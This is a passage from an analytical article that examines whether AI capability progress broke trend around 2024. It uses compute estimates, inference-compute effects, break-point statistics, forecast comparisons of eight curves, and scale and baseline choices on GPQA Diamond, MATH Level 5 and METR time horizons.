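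Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and a chart of total training compute can hide how fast that part is growing. Epoch AI estimated in *How far can reasoning models scale* that compute for reasoning training rose about tenfold from o1 to o3. If reasoning training was 1% of o1's total, a tenfold increase would have added only 9% to that total. On the chart, o3 would be almost directly above o1, and the whole gain would be attributed to a better method even though some of it came from extra compute.

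On the Rosetta scale, o3 is 0.23 units above o1. Even if this gain came entirely from reasoning compute, it is smaller than the 0.39 units that the LLaMA families would gain from a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute. But a tenfold increase in a small part of the compute budget takes far less additional compute than a tenfold increase in all of it. Epoch AI expected this advantage to run out, perhaps within a year, once reasoning training took up much of the total. Growth in reasoning compute would then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

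### Compute spent on each answer

The equation C = k·ln F + b leaves out inference compute, so any gain from working longer on an answer is also counted in b. A standard language model uses roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Active parameters are the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each token. A model with 100 billion of them uses about 10^14 operations to write 500 tokens, and 20 times as many to write 10,000. Reasoning models write much more before answering, so a comparison with GPT-4o combines the effects of better training and more compute per question.

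Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking, and suggested that each contributed about half of the benefit. Reasoning models beat their base models in mathematics and science even with the extra thinking switched off. If an equal split applied to the gain of 0.51 units from GPT-4o to o1, training alone would account for about 0.26 units. That is equivalent to 4.6 times the training compute instead of 21 times, because halving a capability gain reduces the compute multiple to its square root.

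In OpenAI's published curve for o1, accuracy on AIME rises steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for thinking. Letting o1 answer each problem up to 1,000 times added about 1.5 in log-odds, less than half the 3.3 gained between GPT-4o and a single answer from o1. Repeated sampling therefore can't account for most of the improvement on AIME, though each single answer from o1 already included a long chain of reasoning.

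Developers now usually let users choose how long a reasoning model thinks, so one model can have several valid scores on the same benchmark. These scores line up vertically on a chart by release date but form a curve on a chart by inference compute, which lets analysts compare models by their whole curves instead of single scores.

The following made-up results show why this matters.

| Cost per question | Old model | New model | Difference in points |
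|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 40% | 42% | 2 |
| $0.10 | 45% | 60% | 15 |
| $1.00 | 48% | 75% | 27 |

If testers ran the old model at its cheapest setting and the new one at its most expensive, a chart by release date would show a jump of 35 points. At equal cost, the difference is between 2 and 27 points. The new model is hardly better at the cheapest setting, but it improves much more with extra spending. Whether that counts as a break depends on what the analyst wants to know. The highest setting is relevant to someone worried about the most dangerous thing a model can do, while a company answering millions of routine questions may care only about the cheapest.

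Most capability indexes don't hold inference compute constant. Ho and colleagues used a model's best result when it had been evaluated in several settings. Epoch AI's ECI table lists o1 at high effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking alongside GPT-4o and other models that answer directly. This is reasonable for tracking the best available performance, but part of the rise after September 2024 therefore reflects greater use of inference compute. Settings can also differ between companies. According to 机器之心, Anthropic compared Claude models in their best internal configuration with OpenAI's models in their public one.

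Dollar cost is easier to find than inference compute but harder to compare over time. Prices fall when chips improve and when companies accept lower profits, so an old model at its original price may look worse than it would at today's price. A fair comparison uses prices from the same date. Token counts are also a poor substitute for compute, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

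### When compute figures are missing or wrong

Developers of closed models usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Many points on a public compute chart are therefore outsiders' estimates, based on clues such as a company's hardware and the prices it charges.

Those estimates were too high for Claude. In December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), that was far less than outsiders had assumed, even for some models that advanced the frontier.

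*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, shows how much a careful compute estimate can change. Vladimir Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, based partly on Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. After the disclosure, Nesov considered a figure about four times lower, which assumes half as many chips and a more precise number format in which each chip performs about half as many operations per second. Nesov also noted that because the disclosure refers to "most" models, the largest ones could still have exceeded 10^26.

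Lowering a model's compute estimate moves the model to the left on the chart without changing its score. The model's b rises by k times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the estimate is reduced. If k is 0.168, a fourfold reduction raises b by 0.23 units, which equals about nine months of improvement in methods at the average rate.

The effect of errors in compute estimates on a trend depends on which models' estimates are wrong. If every estimate is four times too high, correcting them moves all the points left by the same distance and the pattern stays the same. If only the later estimates are too high, the chart understates the improvement in methods. Suppose two models were released two years apart, the later one is 1.1 units more capable, and outsiders estimate that it used 16 times as much compute. Methods then seem to have become 6.6 times as efficient each year. If the later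 model used only four times as much compute, methods became 13 times as efficient each year.

An error in the other direction would make a break appear where there was none. The disclosure covers models from 2026, so it doesn't show how accurate the compute estimates for 2024 and 2025 are. But it makes it hard to defend any conclusion based on small differences in estimated compute between closed models. MIRI's 60-fold estimate also relies on Epoch AI's training compute figures, and Ho and colleagues used compute data from outside the companies too.

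Even a correct compute figure may omit compute that contributed to a model's performance. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total doesn't include the larger model's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but they suspect that even o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including the distilled models changed their central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year. Running experiments and generating synthetic training data also use compute that a figure for the final training run omits.

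### Pretraining loss as a substitute

Pretraining loss partly gets around the secrecy, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now published it for a series of models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that this loss reflects a model's capability much better than total training compute does. An analyst can put loss on the horizontal axis and ask whether capability rose more than better text prediction would explain.

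At OpenAI, the faster rise in capability from 2024 came mostly from what the company did after pretraining, including the models' extra reasoning when answering. With almost no change in pretraining loss, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 12 points below o3. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026.

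Each company measures loss on its own data, so the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. That could distort a comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not one between GPT-4o and o1 if both divide text in the same way.

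## Fitting the lines and testing for a break

After choosing the scale, baseline and horizontal axis, an analyst still has to decide whether the trend's slope changed. In Epoch AI's test, the most fully documented, the ECI rises nearly twice as fast from April 2024. The evidence is stronger for the speed-up than for its date, though several checks weaken both. The date is probably too early if scores jumped when reasoning models arrived.

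### Two joined lines through 17 records

Epoch AI took its extended table of 149 models and kept only those that set a new record on release, which left 17. It then fitted this equation:

ECI = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date in years and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before T, so the line rises b points a year until then and b + c points a year afterward. The two lines meet at T, so the equation allows a change in slope but no level shift.

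For any fixed T, ordinary least squares gives the values of a, b and c that minimize the total squared error. Epoch AI repeated this for 5,000 candidate dates, leaving out the earliest and latest parts of the record, and kept the date with the smallest error.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
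| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which involves drawing models at random from the data (allowing repeats), finding the frontier again, refitting the lines, and seeing how much the answers vary. The whole interval for the speed-up lies above 1. The interval for the date covers 17 months, from three days after GPT-4's release to 24 days before o1-preview's.

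Ho and colleagues ran a similar fit on the Rosetta scale and also put the break in April 2024, with progress rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. In ECI points, those rates are about 8.4 and 16.4 a year. The two fits agree closely, but this adds little independent support because the indexes draw on much the same benchmark scores.

METR's time horizons are a better check because METR runs its own tasks. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up in that data, 40%, and dated it later, to October 2024. Some of that speed-up may come from the range of task lengths over which Nguyen and Fithian found little change in difficulty.

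### How much better two lines fit

On the ECI data, two joined lines leave about 42% less squared error than a single line. Epoch AI used the AIC to judge whether that improvement justifies the extra complexity, counting two estimated parameters for the single line and four for the joined lines, including the date at which they meet.

The AIC is 48.8 for one line and 43.6 for two. Half the difference is 2.6, and e^2.6 is about 13.5, so by this measure two lines are about 13.5 times as likely as one to be the better description. BIC, a related criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily here, gives a ratio of 5.7.

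With only 17 points, the AIC needs the small-sample correction described earlier for S-curves.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated numbers (k) | 2 | 4 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| Correction, 2k(k+1) ÷ (17 − k − 1) | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.9 | 40 ÷ 12 = 3.3 |
| Corrected AIC | 49.7 | 46.9 |

The gap shrinks from 5.2 to 2.7, so the evidence for two lines is about 4 to 1 (e^(2.7 ÷ 2) ≈ 3.9) instead of 13.5 to 1. If k also includes the size of the random scatter, as it did for the S-curves, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

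Epoch AI also resampled the frontier 2,000 times and found that two lines had a lower AIC than one in 90% of the samples and a lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages overstate the support for two lines, because a resample of 17 points with repeats contains only about 11 different ones. AIC and BIC still count all 17 as separate evidence, which makes it easier for the more flexible two-line fit to win.

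The early data are another weakness. Six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those appeared within 97 days of each other in the winter of 2021–22. The fitted line runs about 6 points above Gopher, 6 below GPT-3.5 and 5 below GPT-4. Those three misses account for three-quarters of the remaining squared error. No model released after the break is more than 2.6 points from its line.

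The AIC calculation assumes that points scatter equally around both lines, and here they clearly don't. The early points also deviate from their line in a pattern, because the "old trend" of 8.3 points a year averages the steep rise up to GPT-4 with the slow year after it.

### The price of searching for the date

Even if nothing changed in 2024, scores would still vary around the old trend line, and at some date that variation would happen to look like a change in slope. Someone who tries thousands of dates and keeps the one that fits best will find it. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

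Moving the corner by a day barely changes the fit, so tests at neighbouring dates give similar results. Trying 5,000 dates therefore raises the risk of a false positive far less than running 5,000 unrelated tests would, but still more than running one.

The sup-F test corrects for the search. For each candidate date, the analyst calculates

F = (error of one line − error of two lines) ÷ (error of two lines ÷ (n − 3))

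where "error" is the total squared error and n is the number of points. The test uses the largest F over all the dates ("sup" is short for supremum). It compares that value with the largest F that the same search produces in data without a break, and not with the usual table for a single date chosen in advance.

Epoch AI relied on the AIC, the BIC and resampling instead, but its published figures are enough for a rough version of the F test. The largest F is about 10. If someone had chosen April 8, 2024 as the break date beforehand, an F that large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. Searching the middle 80% of the record for a break raises that to roughly 4%, assuming evenly spaced points and independent errors with equal variance.

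The search therefore makes a false break about six times as likely, though the result is still just below the conventional 5% threshold. The 4% figure is only a guide, because the real points are unevenly spaced, their errors are unequal, and each has to be higher than the last. The search also tends to exaggerate the size of the break, because it tends to pick dates at which chance widened the difference between the slopes.

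Ho and colleagues used simulated data to measure false alarms. They created models whose capability grew faster after a known date and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, generated noisy scores, and ran their whole method on those scores. The method flagged an acceleration if the fitted slope after the break was more than a chosen multiple of the slope before it.

When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Detection took 4.1 times as long when noise was four times the baseline level as when it was half the baseline level. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

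Ho and colleagues then generated data with no acceleration at all. The method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that a doubling had occurred by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. They therefore recommend using it with other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

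On the real scores, the speed-up was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so their rule did not flag 2024. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.95 from 2, so this result depends more on where they set the threshold than on what happened in 2024.

### Why the fitted break comes before o1-preview

A break in April 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, since the first of them came out in September. The mismatch is partly due to the equation, which requires the two lines to meet at the break. If scores jumped, the fitted line has to start bending before the jump.

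Suppose the index rises 8 points a year, jumps by 5 points on the day reasoning models arrive, and then rises 14 points a year. With t measured in years from that day, the old line is 8t and the new one is 5 + 14t. They meet where

8t = 5 + 14t, so t = −5 ÷ 6

which is ten months before the jump. Nothing happened on that date. It is simply where the new line, extended backwards, crosses the old one.

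A least-squares fit won't usually put the corner that early, because the models released in those ten months still lie on the old line and pull the corner towards the jump. If releases are evenly spaced over two and a half years before the jump and a year and a half after it, the best-fitting corner comes almost five months before the jump, and the fitted slopes are 8 and 16. Epoch AI's corner came five months before o1-preview, with slopes of 8.3 and 15.5.

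The match is partly luck, since real releases were not evenly spaced, but it shows that a jump in September could produce a corner in April. The jump would also inflate the estimated speed-up. In the example, the true speed-up is 1.75 times and the fitted one is 2 times. The bootstrap interval for the date does not account for the misplaced corner, because every refit also uses joined lines.

People discussing the break online have proposed other causes that assume the spring date is correct. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, which makes chatbots more helpful, is too old to explain a break then, because OpenAI was using it by early 2022. A secret method shared by all the leading companies is hard to believe, since something that important would probably have leaked.

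Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a better candidate. Companies could have used it before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a model that answered directly, and DeepSeek had published a way to do this training with less compute earlier that year. More careful selection of training data is another possibility, though it is hard to date.

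The scores give these explanations some support. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5.

The joined lines therefore only partly explain the early bend. Ordinary models also began improving faster in the spring of 2024, at least compared with the flat year before, and a jump later that year would have pulled the fitted corner earlier too. There are too few points to estimate how much each contributed.

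### Eight curves judged by their forecasts

A fairer comparison would allow for jumps in scores, include smooth curves as well as ones with corners, and test each curve on scores that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI did all three in April 2026, when it compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML.

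| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Both the level and the rate can differ |
| One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | The rate changes at most once, without a jump |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
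| Power law | The rate rises, quickly or slowly depending on the exponent |
| Exponential | The rate approaches a fixed percentage rise each year |
| Hyperbola | Scores become infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the record, forecast everything after it, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first forecasts for the ECI used data up to June 2024, and those for time horizons used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI measured errors at several forecast distances but decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors at six months. An extra corner doesn't automatically help a curve in this test, because a corner that only fits noise makes the forecasts worse.

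To check whether the top-ranked curve would stay on top, Epoch AI recalculated the ranking after dropping each observation in turn, or a tenth of the record at a time for daily data. Any curve that ranked above the overall leader in at least 5% of these trials also counted among the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. However, several accelerating curves also forecast well on each measure, so the comparison is good evidence against a single straight line but gives little indication of which shape should replace it.

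The winning fit also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, because none were public and a slope needs at least two points. The fit's success depends on the later forecasts, and on Epoch AI knowing by 2026 which difference between models had turned out to matter.

On the WeirdML index, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that the single line did best because companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, though the index's short early record may also explain the result.

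The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has since tested models on some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at judgement, but not whether progress there sped up, because there are no scores for older models to compare them with.

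When Epoch AI updated the two separate lines in September 2026, the frontier of reasoning models had risen about 14 points a year and that of non-reasoning models about 6. The reasoning line is based on 13 models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the non-reasoning line on 10, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning.

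When o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the line for ordinary models. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024, so this corner date, too, falls before any reasoning model existed. The reasoning line is 2.2 times as steep, but the slower line includes the quiet year after GPT-4. In the following year, ordinary models gained 11 points, which is closer to the reasoning line's 14 points a year than to the slower line's 6.

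### A forecast from September 2024

Forecasting from a single date makes the size of the surprise easier to see. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frontier as it stood at the start of September 2024 and extended it. The line slightly underestimated the next year of progress. They chose that date to give the forecast the hardest possible test, since the first reasoning models appeared days later. Every model that raised the frontier from October onwards was a reasoning model.

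The same exercise on Epoch AI's extended ECI table fits a least-squares line to the nine records from Gopher to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The line rises 8.3 points a year. The 90% range in the next table allows for the scatter of the earlier models around that line.

| Model | Release | Forecast for that date | 90% range | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 135.0 | 125.6–144.5 | 142.3 |
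| o3 | April 2025 | 137.8 | 127.9–147.6 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 140.3 | 130.0–150.6 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 142.7 | 131.9–153.4 | 154.0 |

Every forecast was too low, and the gap grew from 7 points to 11. By GPT-5's release, the frontier was about 14 months ahead of the line, a large error for anyone who had planned around the central forecast.

But a forecaster who used the range would have had no strong reason to reject the old trend until Gemini 3 Pro, 14 months after o1-preview. Scores before 2024 were so scattered that even when the pace nearly doubled, new records took that long to leave the range. The four misses are all in the same direction, which adds some evidence, but less than four independent misses would, because each record builds on the one before. The table also uses scores that Epoch AI calculated in hindsight, and a forecaster in 2024 would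 have had fewer benchmarks to work with.

### The case that growth is already levelling off

All the fits above assume that progress stayed fast after it sped up. Ge and colleagues accept that reasoning training produced a surge in 2024 and 2025 but argue that the surge will end. The simple version of their view is an S-curve for METR's time horizons that is steepest in June 2025.

The more serious form treats AI as a product of two technologies:

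time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base factor covers pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning factor applies only to models that have reasoning training and are using it. Each factor follows a separate S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight them. In the fit to METR's data, the base factor's curve was steepest on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning factor's curve was projected to be steepest on June 6, 2026.

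The argument behind the equation is good. New technologies often improve fastest soon after their introduction, and companies had been training models to reason on a large scale for little more than a year. Larger pretraining runs were becoming too expensive to sustain the earlier growth on their own. If one technology takes over as another levels off, the combined growth can look exponential for years, then stop when no successor arrives. Extending the trend therefore assumes another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which cannot be predicted from a line fitted to past scores.

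Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last curve passes its midpoint. The theorem explains a plateau better than it explains 2024, when time horizons began to double faster, because the percentage growth rate of any such product only falls. The fitted equation can reproduce a speed-up only because the reasoning factor switches on partway through.

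The simple S-curve has the same problem, but measuring the error in minutes hides it. A curve that closely fits the 2025 models puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute, whereas METR measured about five minutes.

Newer models also count against the simple curve. The curve was halfway to its ceiling around June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the implied ceiling is between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the dataset. METR estimated its horizon at 4.8 hours on the old task suite and 5.3 on the new one, though the interval included values below the ceiling.

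Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the simple S-curve's ceiling, because *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives its 12-hour horizon an interval that starts at 5.3 hours. METR measured the model on the new suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% too puts it at roughly five to six hours, at the very bottom of that interval. The simple S-curve fit past scores more closely than any other curve Ge and colleagues compared, with an error of 27 against 204 for the two-factor version, yet its forecast failed within a month of the paper's publication in February 2026.

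The two-factor version has not failed in the same way. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens, so results from before that summer can't count against it. Ge and colleagues present it as a plausible alternative worth testing, not a firm prediction.

Later results so far count against it. METR's updated time-horizon plot, published in November 2026 with much longer tasks, still shows exponential growth for some abilities, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues, writing the same month, describe abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate for Anthropic puts progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, whereas a plateau would require progress to slow.

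The ECI briefly looked more like a plateau. In Epoch AI's data, no model released in the two months after Claude Fable 5 beat its score of 162.5. By November the record was 174. Epoch AI changed its method in between, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the change is unlikely to account for the whole 11.5-point difference.

A plateau could still exist in work that these measures leave out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated one.

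The size of that gap reflects differences between benchmark tasks and messy real work, and is weak evidence about the shape of the trend. The slower growth is more relevant, because it suggests that a faster benchmark trend may not fully carry over to real work. But it was measured over only four months at one company, and the internal record doesn't go back to 2024, so we can't use it to tell whether the trend in real work broke.

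## The same scores read as a break and as a continuation

The effect of the scale and the baseline is easiest to see when everything else stays fixed. Epoch AI ran dozens of models released between mid-2023 and September 2024 on GPQA Diamond with the same prompt. Seven of them set records without reasoning training. The table's last column gives log-odds corrected for a 25% guessing floor.

| Model | Release | Score | Corrected log-odds |
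|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33% | −2.13 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% | −1.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43% | −1.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 45% | −1.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 48% | −0.82 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% | −0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | −0.35 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70% | 0.41 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 76% | 0.75 |
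| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.5% | 1.35 |

The first row shows a June 2023 update of GPT-4, because Epoch AI could not get results for the original March version. The last two scores come from separate Epoch AI analyses. Epoch AI measured 84.5% for GPT-5. It measured 71.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and had put that model 4 points below o1, which implies a score of about 76% for o1. OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1.

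### Four fits to GPQA Diamond

The four fits below all end with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two start with GPT-4, and two start with GPT-3.5, the obvious start for a long baseline. The only GPT-3.5 version in these results dates from January 2024 and set no record, so the longer fits use its score of 30% as a rough stand-in for the original model's score and date it March 2022, when the original was released.

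Each cell shows the score the old trend line predicts, the 90% range around that prediction, and how many months ahead of the line the model was.

| Scale and baseline | o1-preview (actual 70%) | o1 (about 76%) | GPT-5 (84.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from GPT-3.5 | 53% (42–63), 19 months | 55% (45–66), 23 months | 62% (50–75), 24 months |
| Accuracy, from GPT-4 | 58% (53–63), 7 months | 63% (58–69), 8 months | 76% (68–83), 5 months |
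| Log-odds, from GPT-3.5 | 55% (45–67), 10 months | 60% (48–72), 11 months | 72% (57–84), 10 months |
| Log-odds, from GPT-4 | 61% (54–69), 4 months | 69% (61–76), 3 months | 84% (76–90), 0 months |

The same three scores can be described in four ways, depending on the scale and baseline. Measured in accuracy from GPT-3.5, the lead is large and still growing, so the slope changed. In log-odds from GPT-3.5, the lead stays at about 10 months, which is a level shift without a lasting change of pace. In accuracy from GPT-4, there is a jump, but progress afterwards is slower, at 16 points a year instead of 20. In log-odds from GPT-4, the trend continues, with o1-preview barely above its range and GPT-5 exactly on the old trend line.

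The scale matters because log-odds give more weight to gains near the level of random guessing. The 10-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo equals 0.97 logits, slightly more than the 14.5-point gain from o1-preview to GPT-5. The old trend therefore looks steeper in log-odds, and later scores have to rise faster to count as a break. The baseline also matters, because including GPT-3.5 flattens the old trend. GPT-3.5 scored only 3 points less than GPT-4, which came out more than a year later.

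The two fits from GPT-3.5 are less reliable because they start barely above the guessing floor. Shifting that first score by its standard error of 3 points changes GPT-5's lead in log-odds from 10 months to either 2 months or more than 17, depending on the direction. The guessing floor may also be the wrong baseline for weak models. Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5-34B scored 14% and 6%, far below chance, probably because many of their answers weren't in the fixed format that Epoch AI's prompt specified.

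The continuation in the last row holds up better. Raising or lowering GPT-4's score by 3 points moves GPT-5 by about two and a half months relative to the trend. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, so the ceiling can't be much lower than that. Setting it at 98% puts GPT-5 less than a month ahead of trend. A change in Epoch AI's test setup could matter more. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 58% in the results used here and 55% in another set of Epoch AI runs. If GPT-5 would have scored 3 points higher in the older setup, it was two months ahead of trend.

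With the scale and baseline that suit them best, GPQA Diamond scores show a small, temporary lead for the first reasoning models and little sign of a lasting change.

### Mathematics gives a different answer

The MATH Level 5 benchmark consists of the 1,324 hardest questions in the MATH test set, according to Epoch AI. Models write out their answers instead of choosing from a list, so the scores don't need correcting for guesses. Only three models that weren't trained to reason set records in Epoch AI's results: GPT-4 (21%), GPT-4 Turbo (36%) and GPT-4o (48%). The model used in place of GPT-3.5 scored 15%.

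OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same day. The smaller one, o1-mini, scored higher on this test and is the frontier model in the next table. GPT-5 later scored 98%.

| Scale and baseline | o1-mini (actual 81%) | GPT-5 (98%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from GPT-3.5 | 48%, 27 months | 61%, 30 months |
| Accuracy, from GPT-4 | 59%, 9 months | 85%, 5 months |
| Log-odds, from GPT-3.5 | 50%, 23 months | 66%, 52 months |
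| Log-odds, from GPT-4 | 61%, 9 months | 84%, 21 months |

On MATH Level 5, all four fits put the reasoning models well ahead of the trend, and log-odds make the break look larger. GPT-5 was 5 months ahead of the line from GPT-4 in accuracy and 21 months ahead in log-odds, because cutting the error rate from 19% to 2% is a small gain in percentage points but a large one in odds. Log-odds removed most of the break on GPQA Diamond but enlarged it here, so choosing them doesn't bias an analysis towards continuity.

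A comparison by Epoch AI also suggests that reasoning training helped more with mathematics than with science. OpenAI's o1 outscored Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 29 points on MATH Level 5 and 20 points on GPQA Diamond.

But three models are too few for a reliable baseline, and ordinary models were also departing from the earlier trend. o1-preview scored 68% on MATH Level 5. Twelve days later, Google released an update of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no reasoning training and scored 67%. The test has 1,324 questions, so a one-point difference is well within the margin of error. o1-preview therefore led ordinary models on this test for less than two weeks, although o1-mini's lead was large.

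### Six fits to METR's tasks

With METR's software tasks, the comparison can include o3 and the baseline can start much earlier. Before reasoning models, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the records. Epoch AI lists each model's average score on the tasks as well as its time horizon, so the same results can be plotted on three scales.

| Scale and baseline | o1 (56%, 39 minutes) | o3 (65%, 91 minutes) | GPT-5 (70%, 137 minutes) |
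|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, from GPT-2 | 50%, 9 months | 53%, 19 months | 55%, 23 months |
| Average score, from GPT-4 | 52%, 5 months | 55%, 13 months | 58%, 15 months |
| Log-odds of score, from GPT-2 | 53%, 3 months | 57%, 10 months | 60%, 12 months |
| Log-odds of score, from GPT-4 | 52%, 5 months | 55%, 13 months | 58%, 16 months |
| Logarithm of time horizon, from GPT-2 | 40 minutes, 0 months | 61 minutes, 4 months | 92 minutes, 4 months |
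| Logarithm of time horizon, from GPT-4 | 29 minutes, 4 months | 39 minutes, 10 months | 53 minutes, 12 months |

In five of the six fits, the lead over the trend grows from o1 to o3 and again from o3 to GPT-5, as it would if the slope had changed. The exception uses METR's own scale and the longest baseline. In that fit, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, o1 is exactly on trend, and o3 and GPT-5 are both 4 months ahead, which is less than one doubling time.

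The disagreement is even clearer when comparing whole generations of GPT models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4's time horizon was about 36 times GPT-3's, that GPT-5's is about 25 times GPT-4's, and that both gains fit the long-run trend. The first gain took 34 months and the second 29. For the same three models on the same tasks, progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was only about 5% faster than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in doublings of the time horizon per year, but 1.5 times as fast in log-odds of the average score and twice as fast in the average score itself.

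### Why some scale always makes the line straight

On any test, rising scores form a straight line on some scale that keeps them in the same order, and the proof is short.

Let the record scores be s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, and let the dates on which models set them be t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. Define a new scale g by giving each record score its own date:

g(sᵢ) = tᵢ

Straight segments between neighbouring values define g for the scores in between. The record scores and their dates both increase, so g always gives a higher score a higher value. On a chart of g(score) against date, the records are the points (tᵢ, tᵢ), which lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

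The same construction can produce a break as easily as remove one. If we replace the dates on the right-hand side with the heights of a line that bends in January 2024, the records will also bend in January 2024. Whether the slope changes therefore depends on both the scores and the scale.

A scale that straightens the GPQA Diamond trend has to count the rise from 56% to 70%, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, as 84 days of progress, and the rise from 70% to 84.5%, between o1-preview and GPT-5, as 329 days. Nobody would have proposed that scale before seeing the release dates. Analysts choose log-odds for reasons unrelated to release dates, so a straight line in log-odds is more informative than one on a scale fitted to those dates.

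The proof also covers only one series at a time. Suppose company A's models reach 40%, 50% and 60% on a test in January of three successive years. Company B's models also take a year to go from 40% to 50%, but only six months to go from 50% to 60%. On any scale that makes A's progress a straight line, the two gains are equal, so B's line bends upward at 50%, where its speed doubles.

### The argument that no scale has equal steps

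A defender of log-odds or the ECI could argue that one scale is correct, as with temperature, where the step from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 30 to 31. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like these, so questions about whether progress sped up have no firm answer.

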